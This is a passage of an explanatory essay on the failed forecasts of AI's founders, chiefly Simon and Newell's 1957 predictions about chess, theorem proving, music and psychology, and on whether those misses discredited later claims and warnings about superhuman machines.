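# Failed early AI forecasts and the credibility of claims about superhuman machines

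## What is meant by saying that failed forecasts discredited talk of superhuman machines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require thought in people. Between 1957 and about 1970, several of its founders said that machines would match or surpass human thought within years or a few decades. The dates passed without such machines. According to one account, the failed forecasts discredited the whole subject, so that anyone who later spoke of superhuman machines, whether to promise them or to warn about them, sounded like another person selling hype. This account combines several claims about what the founders said, what their audiences concluded and why, and some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

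### How the field began

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then left to people, and improve themselves, and they thought ten researchers could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in two months. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop, which met in 1956, though some visitors stayed only a few hours. According to Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, the group came nowhere near building a thinking machine, but the term "artificial intelligence" remained in use.

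In *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh traces the three leading American centres of AI research to four people: Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy at MIT, McCarthy again at Stanford, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at what became Carnegie Mellon University. They needed the biggest computers available, and in the 1950s and 1960s the armed forces paid for most of those. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh writes that ARPA, a research agency the US Department of Defense formed in 1958, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. He thinks the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. If so, researchers who missed a predicted date could lose funding as well as reputation.

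All four men came to favour symbolic AI, the dominant early approach, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The standard example is Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which was built to prove theorems of formal logic. It treated possible chains of deduction as branches of a tree and searched for a branch that ended in the theorem. To keep the tree to a manageable size, it dropped unpromising branches using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing the best answer. It proved most of the theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous logic textbook. Early enthusiasts hoped that methods that worked on one such task would carry over to many other kinds of intellectual work, and anyone who shared that hope could think general machine intelligence was fairly close. Nearly all of today's AI systems use a rival approach, which trains networks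 of simulated neurons on large amounts of data.

The main events since then:

- 1957: At a banquet in Pittsburgh, Simon gives a talk that he and Newell publish as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It includes the forecast that a computer will be world chess champion within ten years.
- 1965: The mathematician I. J. Good defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus publishes his first critique of AI.
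- 1966: An American scientific committee reports badly on machine translation, and US government money for it dries up.
- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill advises a British research council against ambitious work on machine intelligence.
- 1981: Japan announces its "Fifth Generation" computer project. Companies and governments pour money into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task.
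- 1984: Senior researchers on a conference panel warn of an "AI winter", a sharp fall in money for AI and in public faith in it. One begins late in the decade. Whether there had already been one in the 1970s is a matter of dispute.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes a long argument that machines far more intelligent than people could be a threat to human survival.
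- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, calls for a six-month pause in training AI systems.
- 2025: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that human-level AI is "coming into view". Many researchers regard such claims as marketing, reports Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*.

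### Three claims that a missed date affects differently

Suppose an engineer says in 1960 that people can build human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. She adds that the machine will exist by 1980 and that its owners would have trouble controlling it. She has made a feasibility claim, a timing claim and a danger claim. By 1981, no one has built such a machine.

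Her timing claim is false, and her feasibility claim is somewhat less credible than before. A listener in 1960 might have put the chance that the machine was possible at 80%, and the chance that a possible machine would arrive by 1980 at 50%. That gives three outcomes: possible and on time (40%), possible but late (40%), and impossible (20%). By 1981, with no machine built, the listener can rule out the first. "Possible but late" makes up 40 of the remaining 60 points, so the chance that the machine is possible falls from 80% to about 67%. The fall would be larger for a listener who had felt sure that a possible machine would come quickly, and very small for one who had expected a long wait.

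The engineer's claim that the machine would be dangerous is about what it would do if it existed. Nobody has seen such a machine behave, so the forecast year passing without one is almost no evidence about how it would behave. The missed forecast can still matter indirectly. If the machine is less likely to be possible, the overall chance of harm from it is lower. Anyone who believed in the danger only because this engineer said so also has a reason to trust her less.

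Bostrom (2014) makes the same separation in *Superintelligence*, writing that AI is not impossible just because some people predicted it too early. He says the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw, but that how great they are is still an open question. He also thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were moderately small. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes a similar argument using home insurance, which makes sense even for people who don't expect a fire. A non-negligible risk is likewise enough to justify modest spending on safety research.

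People tend to combine claims about when superhuman machines will arrive with other claims about them. A warning that people must act this decade because the machines are ten years away relies on the timing claim for its urgency. Someone who remembers earlier failed forecasts has a fair reason to doubt the timing, and may then reject the rest of the warning too.

### The credibility discount

From here on, "credibility discount" means lower belief in a new claim about machines matching or surpassing humans because earlier claims of that kind failed. The discount may be justified or unjustified. People apply it when they add twenty years to a new forecast date or stop listening to a warning.

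The word "because" in the definition separates the discount from feasibility skepticism, the view that human-level or superhuman machines are impossible, or too remote to matter now. People can reach that view without any failed forecast. In 1963, Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, considered what to do if machines got smarter than people and started to take over. He judged the problem "a long way in the future", if it ever came, because existing machines performed poorly and were difficult to program. His skepticism did not come from a missed deadline, and Simon's ten-year forecast of a computer chess champion still had four years to run.

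Failed predictions can also count against the doubters. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The Future of Life Institute cites him as a warning against confident denials. Anyone who discounts forecasts of superhuman machines because such forecasts have failed should at least check how accurate the denials have been.

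Several writers have described the discount or something close to it. In a study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that people should therefore expect today's projections to be too optimistic. That is a fairly mild discount on timing. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, treat AI hype as being as old as the research itself.

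Garvey (2018) puts it more strongly in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*: after the first boom, "AI lost credibility, and with it, the ability to make promises." He is referring to researchers who were asking ARPA for money. He also describes how one of them, Edward Feigenbaum, helped bring the money back in the early 1980s by telling Americans that Japan would use AI to dominate the world economy. So even in Garvey's account, a threat involving AI could still frighten audiences who had tired of promises about it, though that threat came from Japan and not from the machines.

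Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) come closest to a plain statement about warnings. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they write that fears of existential risk from AI stayed mostly in the realm of fantasy for decades, partly because the technology had under-delivered on its initial promise. They say this in the introduction to a mathematical paper and offer no historical evidence for it. The claim may well be right, but few people have checked it, perhaps because it sounds obvious.

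### What would have to be true

For failed forecasts to have discredited later warnings, four things must hold:

1. The founders made the forecasts, and the forecasts were prominent.
2. The forecasts failed, and audiences noticed.
3. Audiences extended the lesson to all talk of superhuman machines, including claims by other people about other methods.
4. Audiences set warnings aside for that reason and not for another.

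The original texts can settle what the founders said and when, but it is harder to establish how prominent their statements were. Garvey mentions a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bibliography that listed over 800 publications on the implications of automation between 1956 and 1963. The public was clearly interested in automation in general, but the total doesn't show how many of those writers had thinking machines in mind.

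If funders, journalists or politicians mentioned the failed forecasts at the time, that would be evidence that audiences noticed them. Counts of members or publications are weaker evidence than they seem. Haigh found that membership of the AI group within the main American computing society almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, the supposed depths of the first AI winter. This is evidence against the view that the field was shrinking, but it is a much weaker guide to belief in human-level machines, since a person can join a field for its practical uses and still think its founders' forecasts were nonsense.

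The best way to judge whether audiences generalised from the failures is to look for texts that cite an old failure while rejecting a new claim. Garvey has found a good example in the AI researcher Joseph Weizenbaum's 1983 review of the book in which Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck raised the alarm about Japan. Weizenbaum replied that Simon and Newell had made nearly identical claims a quarter of a century before. He was using the old forecasts to discount claims about a new project in another country. But this is one review, and the danger that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described was economic. A reviewer who used the 1950s forecasts to dismiss a warning about uncontrollable machines would be much better evidence for the thesis.

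Surveys could show whether Weizenbaum was typical. Muehlhauser knew of a 1972 survey that asked experts when human-level machines would arrive, but of no other until 2005. That gap covers most of the years when any loss of credibility from the early forecasts should have been greatest. Counting published forecasts by year could fill part of the gap, but people stop writing about a subject for many reasons besides embarrassment.

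Experiments can test more directly whether failed forecasts cause distrust. A researcher could tell one group that a forecaster had been wrong and another that he had been right, then ask both how much they believe a new claim. Half of each group would hear the claim from the same forecaster and half from a stranger in his field. The answers about the stranger matter more, because the thesis is that failed forecasts hurt the credibility of people who hadn't made them. Even a clear result would show only that people can react this way. Evidence of what readers and officials actually thought in 1975 has to come from what they wrote.

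The hardest part of the claim to establish is that people dismiss warnings about superhuman machines because earlier forecasts failed, since they could have many other reasons. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected skeptics' arguments in order to rebut them. Some skeptics point to a history of overestimating what machines can do. Others say that superhuman machines are centuries away, that nobody understands intelligence well enough to plan for them, that other problems are more pressing, or that such machines are impossible. The belief that they are centuries away might come from the failed forecasts of the 1960s or from working with current systems every day, and the person who holds it may not know which. The researchers in Barfield's report object that the companies making the claims profit from them, which would be grounds for suspicion even if every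 forecast since 1957 had come true.

Missed deadlines cannot explain dismissals of superhuman machines that came before the first deadlines. Bostrom observes that the AI pioneers, most of whom expected human-level machines soon, mostly gave no thought to the possibility that their work might be dangerous. They were still confident of their forecasts, so their neglect of the danger needs another explanation.

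## What did Simon and Newell predict in 1957, and why did they miss?

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh that he and Allen Newell had developed together. His audience was the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to help organisations make decisions, such as how to schedule production. The journal *Operations Research* published the talk early in 1958.

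In the talk, long passages of which are reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon told his audience that their field had so far handled mostly "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known and practical calculation. A problem could be ill-structured because its important variables were words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, or because its goal was vague, as when someone asks how good a school system is. It could also be ill-structured because nobody had a practical way to calculate the answer. Simon said that most of the problems executives decide are ill-structured and that computers would soon be able to handle them.

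He admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned:

- a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A
- a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications
- a computer that played fairly good checkers, and several that could play some chess
- the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music in the style of Palestrina's counterpoint, and whose work "a competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting

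On this basis he made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychologists' theories would be written as programs, or would at least be "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

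Simon then went further, saying that the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be as wide as the range to which people had applied their minds. This is close to a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, but it has no date. In his 2016 study of past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser interprets it as optimism about the next few decades, mainly because Simon made ten-year predictions in the same talk. In 1960, Simon made a similar claim with a date.

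Simon and Newell had less evidence for their large claim than for their four small ones. Chess and logic have clear goals, and are ill-structured only in that they deal in symbols and nobody can calculate the best move or the shortest proof in a reasonable time. Finding valid proofs does not show that a program could draft a sick-leave policy, where much of the work is deciding what a good policy would be.

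### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

Newell had first wanted to program chess. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), the small memories of computers at the time delayed him, and he, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw looked for something simpler. They tried geometry and then settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*.

The program produced its first proof on 9 August 1956. The theorem states that if a statement implies its own falsehood, then it is false: "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". The proof is short:

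1. Take the axiom "(p or p) implies p".
2. Substitute "not-p" for p throughout. This gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. In *Principia*, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q". So rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", and the theorem appears.

Each step in a proof is easy to follow but hard to choose, because a variable can be replaced by an expression of any length and there are always several axioms to start from. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first searched for an axiom or known theorem that would turn into the target by substitution. If it found none, it used the rule that when "A" and "A implies B" are both true, B is true. It searched for a known statement of the form "A implies B" whose second half matched the target, then tried to prove A. That problem could lead to others, and the program chose which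 problems to drop by testing how similar two expressions looked.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of one chapter, in the book's order (*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, 1958). It stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of its proofs was more elegant than the book's. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned down a paper that listed the program as a co-author.

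The Logic Theorist's advantage over exhaustive search must have excited Simon and Newell. It proved in minutes theorems that would have taken hundreds or thousands of years with the main brute-force method that Newell and colleagues had devised. Heuristics seemed to have overcome the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. The heuristics were also general, since working backwards from a goal is useful in geometry and chess, and probably in business. If a few rules of thumb could achieve this on a machine that did 15,000 operations a second, it was natural to think that better rules and faster machines would solve the remaining problems.

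The same experiments gave some reason for doubt. The time for a proof rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step. The program's success also depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. It proved one theorem in a single step, in about ten seconds, when it had all the earlier theorems, but failed when it had only the axioms. When the experimenters added one useful earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded, but the proof took three steps and fifteen minutes.

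Two more steps had multiplied the time by 90, or by between nine and ten for each step. If that rate held, a five-step proof would take most of a day and a ten-step proof about two centuries. These estimates are weak because they rest on only two data points, and the program had different theorems in memory each time. But new and important theorems generally need long proofs, and the program was weakest at those. Newell and colleagues counted the effect of the hint as evidence that the program solved problems in a human way, because people also do better when they get hints and easy problems first.

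The logician Hao Wang soon showed that the task was easier than it had looked. Dreyfus (1965) notes in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. This part of logic has a mechanical test for whether a statement is a theorem, so a well-designed procedure can find proofs systematically. Brute force had looked hopeless partly because the Logic Theorist's makers had compared their program with a bad version of it. Most of mathematics has no such test, so Wang's method wouldn't have led to the important new theorem that Simon and Newell predicted either.

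### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman published the first attack within months. He had invented dynamic programming, a way to solve a long chain of decisions by breaking it into smaller problems. He knew from his own work how explosively such problems grow as they gain variables, and he had named this growth "the curse of dimensionality."

Bellman opened his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* by advising anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time to follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." His more serious complaint, quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was that it is "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words mean when applied to a machine.

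Simon and Newell replied in the same journal with *Letter to the Editor—Reply*. They understood Bellman to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and set out to answer each charge. They stood by their use of "think" and "learn", writing that they had meant the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans."

This answer is at least clear, and it fits what they believed. Simon held all his life that a program that simulates thought is a theory of thought, just as a set of equations can be a theory of planetary motion. But the answer made their claim harder to defend, because if "learn" has its full human meaning, a program that stores 38 theorems and reuses them is weak evidence that machines learn. Bellman could have accepted everything the Logic Theorist did and still denied that it was thinking.

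Bellman wrote his letter in 1958, when all four predictions still had more than nine years to run, so his objection, like Shannon's doubts in 1963, was not a reaction to a missed deadline. Later historians could easily mistake this kind of distrust for disappointment over failed predictions.

### The chess arithmetic

When Simon made his prediction, chess programs were about good enough to beat a beginner. A program written at Los Alamos had beaten one in 1956, on a six-by-six board. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played what Newell, Shaw and Simon called two "passable amateur games" on a full board. The three then wrote their own program, called NSS after their initials. In a 1958 paper that Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the problem-solving power their predictions required. By their own account, NSS was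 not yet fully debugged. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Moderate extrapolation fails in chess because the number of possible lines of play multiplies with each move. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. Looking ahead one move by each side means considering 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines. Looking ahead three moves by each side means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion. A computer that did 15,000 operations a second would need 34 hours to check them all even if each line took a single operation, and in practice each takes many more. Claude Shannon calculated that a machine would have to examine about 10¹²⁰ games to play perfectly by checking whole games. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes that figure as larger than the number of atoms in the known universe.

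If computers double in speed every two years, they become 32 times faster over the ten years of the prediction. But each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, so ten years of faster hardware allows just under one more half-move.

Programmers can greatly reduce the search with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose a program finds that move A leaves the game level whatever the opponent does, and then finds that the first reply it examines to move B captures its queen for nothing. It can drop B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A. This saves most when the program examines the best moves first. In that ideal case, searching six half-moves takes about 86,000 lines instead of the 1.8 billion in a plain search, and gives the same result.

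Ideal pruning doubles the depth that a machine can reach in a given time. It also doubles what the machine gains from extra speed:

| Gain in speed | Extra half-moves, plain search | Extra half-moves, ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 times | 1.94 | 3.89 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.89 | 7.77 |

Even with perfect pruning, a 32-fold increase in computer speed would have let a program search just under two half-moves deeper. Even if computers had become a thousand times faster by 1967, the program would have searched at most about four half-moves deeper, which would not have been enough to raise it from beginner to world champion.

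Several people, including Newell and Simon, came up with the idea independently, and NSS used it. Newell and Simon still meant to win the way strong players seem to, by considering a few good moves and ignoring the rest, rather than by searching everything. Bernstein's program also worked this way. It picked the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four half-moves ahead, which meant examining about 2,400 lines instead of 1.5 million.

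A program that uses this shortcut never examines the moves it leaves out. Even if its rules of thumb include the best move nine times out of ten, the chance that they include it at every point along a line of four half-moves is only about 66%, and over ten half-moves it falls to 35%. Masters are more reliable at picking which moves to consider, and nobody in 1957 could write down the knowledge that makes them so. Newell had been more careful two years earlier, when he described his planned chess program as a set of mechanisms so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work.

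Hans Berliner, a chess master who later won the world correspondence championship, was skeptical at the time. In a memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he recalls that he laughed when he read about the program on which Simon had based his forecast, "because I knew too much about chess". The program had never played a tournament game, and nothing in its play resembled a master's.

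### Chess after the deadline

In 1967, when the ten years ran out, the best-known chess program was Mac Hack, by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. It entered ordinary tournaments, won a few games, and played at about the level of an average club player. This was progress since 1957, but a club player has almost no chance against a world champion.

The next year John McCarthy and a British colleague, Donald Michie, made a more modest forecast. They bet David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, that a program would beat him in a match within ten years. The original stake was £500. In 1978, shortly before the deadline, Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, and won by three and a half points to one and a half, losing one game. Levy was a strong master but well below the world's best. Beating him was an easier goal than the one Simon had set, yet this forecast also failed, eleven years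 after Simon's.

Chess machines improved quickly once they became strong. In 1989 Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, beat Levy in all four games of a match. Some of its designers went on to IBM and built Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, fast enough to search all 1.8 billion lines of six half-moves in about nine seconds without pruning.

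Simon and Newell were right that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but it happened thirty years later than they predicted. They were also wrong about the method. Deep Blue had plenty of chess knowledge, but it won mainly by enormous search, not by the method that had made Simon confident. Berliner observes that it did not play in the style of cognitive psychology.

By 1967 there was good evidence that AI researchers could not be trusted on dates, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no computer would ever beat the chess champion. Seymour Papert of MIT argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that critics were judging all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. In chess, a thousand times turned out to be too little, and several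 million times was about enough. Berliner, who had laughed at the prediction, later led the team behind Hitech, another of the strong machines. Hitech grew partly out of Newell's old observation that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in chess, few enough for special hardware to test them all at once.

### Important new theorems

By the mid-1960s, the most promising candidate for the second prediction was a proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of the *pons asinorum*, the old theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, wrote in a review that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice the proof, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had known it in about 300 AD. The theorem was neither new nor important in the sense Simon's prediction required. Gelernter had also written in 1960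 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but no machine had done so by then.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The theorem was clearly important, since mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than a century. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases and had a computer check them. Some mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that no person could read through, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier and a colleague completed a version that a separate program could verify step by step. The result is still a poor fit to Simon's prediction that a computer would do the discovering, because people had conjectured the theorem and designed the proof.

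The Robbins problem fits the prediction better. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians tried and failed to settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the equations are enough after about eight days of computing. McCune had chosen the problem and adjusted the search, but the machine found the argument, and people could check it. People disagree about whether the theorem is "important", but if it is, the prediction came true 29 years late.

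Someone who thinks the Robbins problem is too minor would have to look to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, the official graders of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, independently checked a Google DeepMind system's work and gave it a gold-medal score. Olympiad problems already have solutions, so the score is not direct evidence that the system can prove new theorems. In May, the company had announced that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a new way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers. It needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's work of 1969. The result is new but modest mathematics, and anyone can verify it by multiplying out the formulas.

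When a company announces that its system has proved a theorem, somebody else needs to check the proof. Mathematicians can read it or run it through a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the announcement and judge whether the theorem is "important", a word Simon left undefined.

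### Music and psychology

The music prediction was so vague that Simon could almost have said it had come true the night he made it. By his account, a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music interesting. The prediction required more than that, since "critics" had to find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music, but he did not say how many critics would have to agree or whether they should know that a computer had written the piece.

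Later successes are also hard to score. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a music professor and an imitation by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. Most of them thought EMI's piece was the real Bach. The result is striking, but the listeners were guessing who wrote the music, not judging how good it was. EMI also worked from Bach's scores, so Bach deserves some of the credit for whatever they liked. We can say only that no such consensus among critics existed by 1967, and that it would be hard to name the year one arrived.

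The evidence is better for psychology, where the ten-year version of the prediction plainly failed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reviewed the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have welcomed the new approach. They found few papers or symposia on computer simulation in the 1960s, and as late as 1969 the Center ran no simulations of thought. In 1965–66 its computer was used for about 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that he and Newell also tried to recruit younger psychologists at their own university, with money already in hand, but most "did not become believers".

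Psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer once they had computers of their own. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date the change to the late 1970s, when personal computers entered the laboratories, and they think that using the machines every day made the idea easier to picture. Simon agreed that unfamiliarity with computers had slowed its acceptance. If so, this prediction missed because most of the people who would have to adopt the idea in 1957 had never used a computer, which had little to do with the combinatorial explosion.

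Whether the prediction has since come true depends on how one reads its second half, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Few theories in psychology are actual programs. Many describe the mind as storing, retrieving and processing information, and a generous reader could count those as such statements, but a strict reader would want the statements to be about programs that somebody had written. When the Association for Computing Machinery gave Newell and Simon its Turing Award in 1975, it credited them as principal instigators of the idea that a symbol system can describe human cognition (citation reprinted in Newell and Simon, 1976). This is strong evidence of their influence, but it doesn't show that most theories in psychology take the form they predicted.

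### How Simon defended the predictions

Simon never took back the four predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a philosopher at Buffalo, wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon's answer is in Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. He gave the reference and advised Rapaport to read the whole article for the reasons behind all four predictions. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

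By then Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, EQP had settled the Robbins problem and many psychologists took it for granted that thinking is a kind of computation. Simon had a good case if the predictions were about what computers would eventually do. But each prediction included the words "within ten years". Those about chess, theorems and psychology all missed that deadline, and the one about music had no clear test. He could call the exercise highly successful only by leaving out the dates. His reasoning is also open to question, at least for chess, since he had expected programs to succeed by choosing moves as people do.

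Simon had another defence of the chess prediction. Over the years, he always told Berliner that science needs such predictions because they motivate a field to pursue important goals, and he would cite Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. This defence has some merit. Carnegie Mellon became a centre of computer chess, and George Baylor, a chess player whom Simon hired as a student, recalls spending years on chess programs while his teacher was "stuck with his prediction".

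But a goal is different from a forecast, and Leonardo did not predict that people would fly within ten years. A researcher choosing a project might welcome an exciting goal even if it was out of reach, but the people at the banquet who managed factories and budgets needed to know what computers would be able to do by 1967, and Simon had told them he was making predictions.

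## What else did the founders of AI forecast, and did they say what is quoted?

In 1957 Simon claimed that machines would in time handle every kind of problem people handle, but he didn't say when. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Writers on AI still often quote this prediction, usually without the sentences around it.

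### Simon's twenty years

Muehlhauser, who looked up many of the famous forecasts in their original context, found that Simon immediately went on to predict which jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving machines, as well as some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon had human-level machine intelligence in mind.

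Simon probably did have it in mind. His argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. He gave an example in another 1960 essay, on whether machines would manage the corporation. Langlois (2002) quotes it at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves either 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. A company that is short of computer time will use it for bookkeeping and keep hiring stenographers, even though the computer takes dictation faster than they do.

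So people could keep their jobs even if machines did everything better. Simon's list of surviving jobs is an economic forecast, and it does not weaken the technical forecast. He began one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically".

The essay on corporations makes a bolder forecast than the famous sentence. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He would be surprised if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within the next decade, but he expected replacing eyes, hands and legs to take much longer. His problem-solving forecast puts human-level machine intelligence at about 1970, ten years before the deadline usually quoted.

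No machine came close by 1970 or by 1980. In 2002, Langlois thought the economic half of the forecast had held up remarkably well, since people still did the jobs that need judgement in confusing situations or manual skill. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, points to a less successful part, in which Simon wrote that more of the working population would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts are elephant drivers) and fewer would be scientists and executives. In the United States, at least, the share of people in professional and managerial jobs rose over the next 25 years.

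Some sources also misdate the famous sentence. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on a website that lists AI predictions, dates it to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and therefore gives the deadline as 1985. American Heritage (2001) also gives 1985. The error matters little, because the forecast failed on either date.

### Minsky and McCarthy

Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33, so his forecast covered perhaps half a century, and it was a weak one because he said only that machines "may" surpass us. He died in 2016, before anyone had built such a machine.

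He was much firmer in 1967, on the second page of *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, a textbook on the mathematical theory of computing. He wrote that machines could already play games, learn to play them, work on abstract mathematics, and handle expressions in ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

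A generation is 25 or 30 years, so Minsky's forecast should have come true by the mid-1990s. By then computers could beat grandmasters at chess, but they could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably identify what was in a photograph. "Few" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, but the forecast failed even on a generous reading. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

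McCarthy's early forecast is hearsay. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963, so he was repeating what somebody told him later. A goal also differs from a forecast, as Simon's defence of his chess prediction showed. Muehlhauser still guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were close to those of Simon and Minsky. One of his reasons is that in 2006 McCarthy said the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his hopes mainly because AI is harder than its founders had thought.

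In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", he said, and you want the Einsteins first. The Manhattan Project had spent enormous sums turning known physics into the first atomic bombs. McCarthy meant that AI still lacked the basic science, so money alone would not produce an intelligent machine. He thought it would take "five to 500 years".

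McCarthy's forecast of five to 500 years is almost impossible to get wrong, since it would fail only if human-level machines arrived before 1982 or still hadn't arrived in 2477. The wide range may also be an honest description of how little he knew. A skeptic who says such machines are too remote to matter can't cite McCarthy for support, because his range began at five years.

### Translation and the perceptron

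Two other claims often appear on lists of AI's broken promises, though neither came from the four men who built the leading American laboratories.

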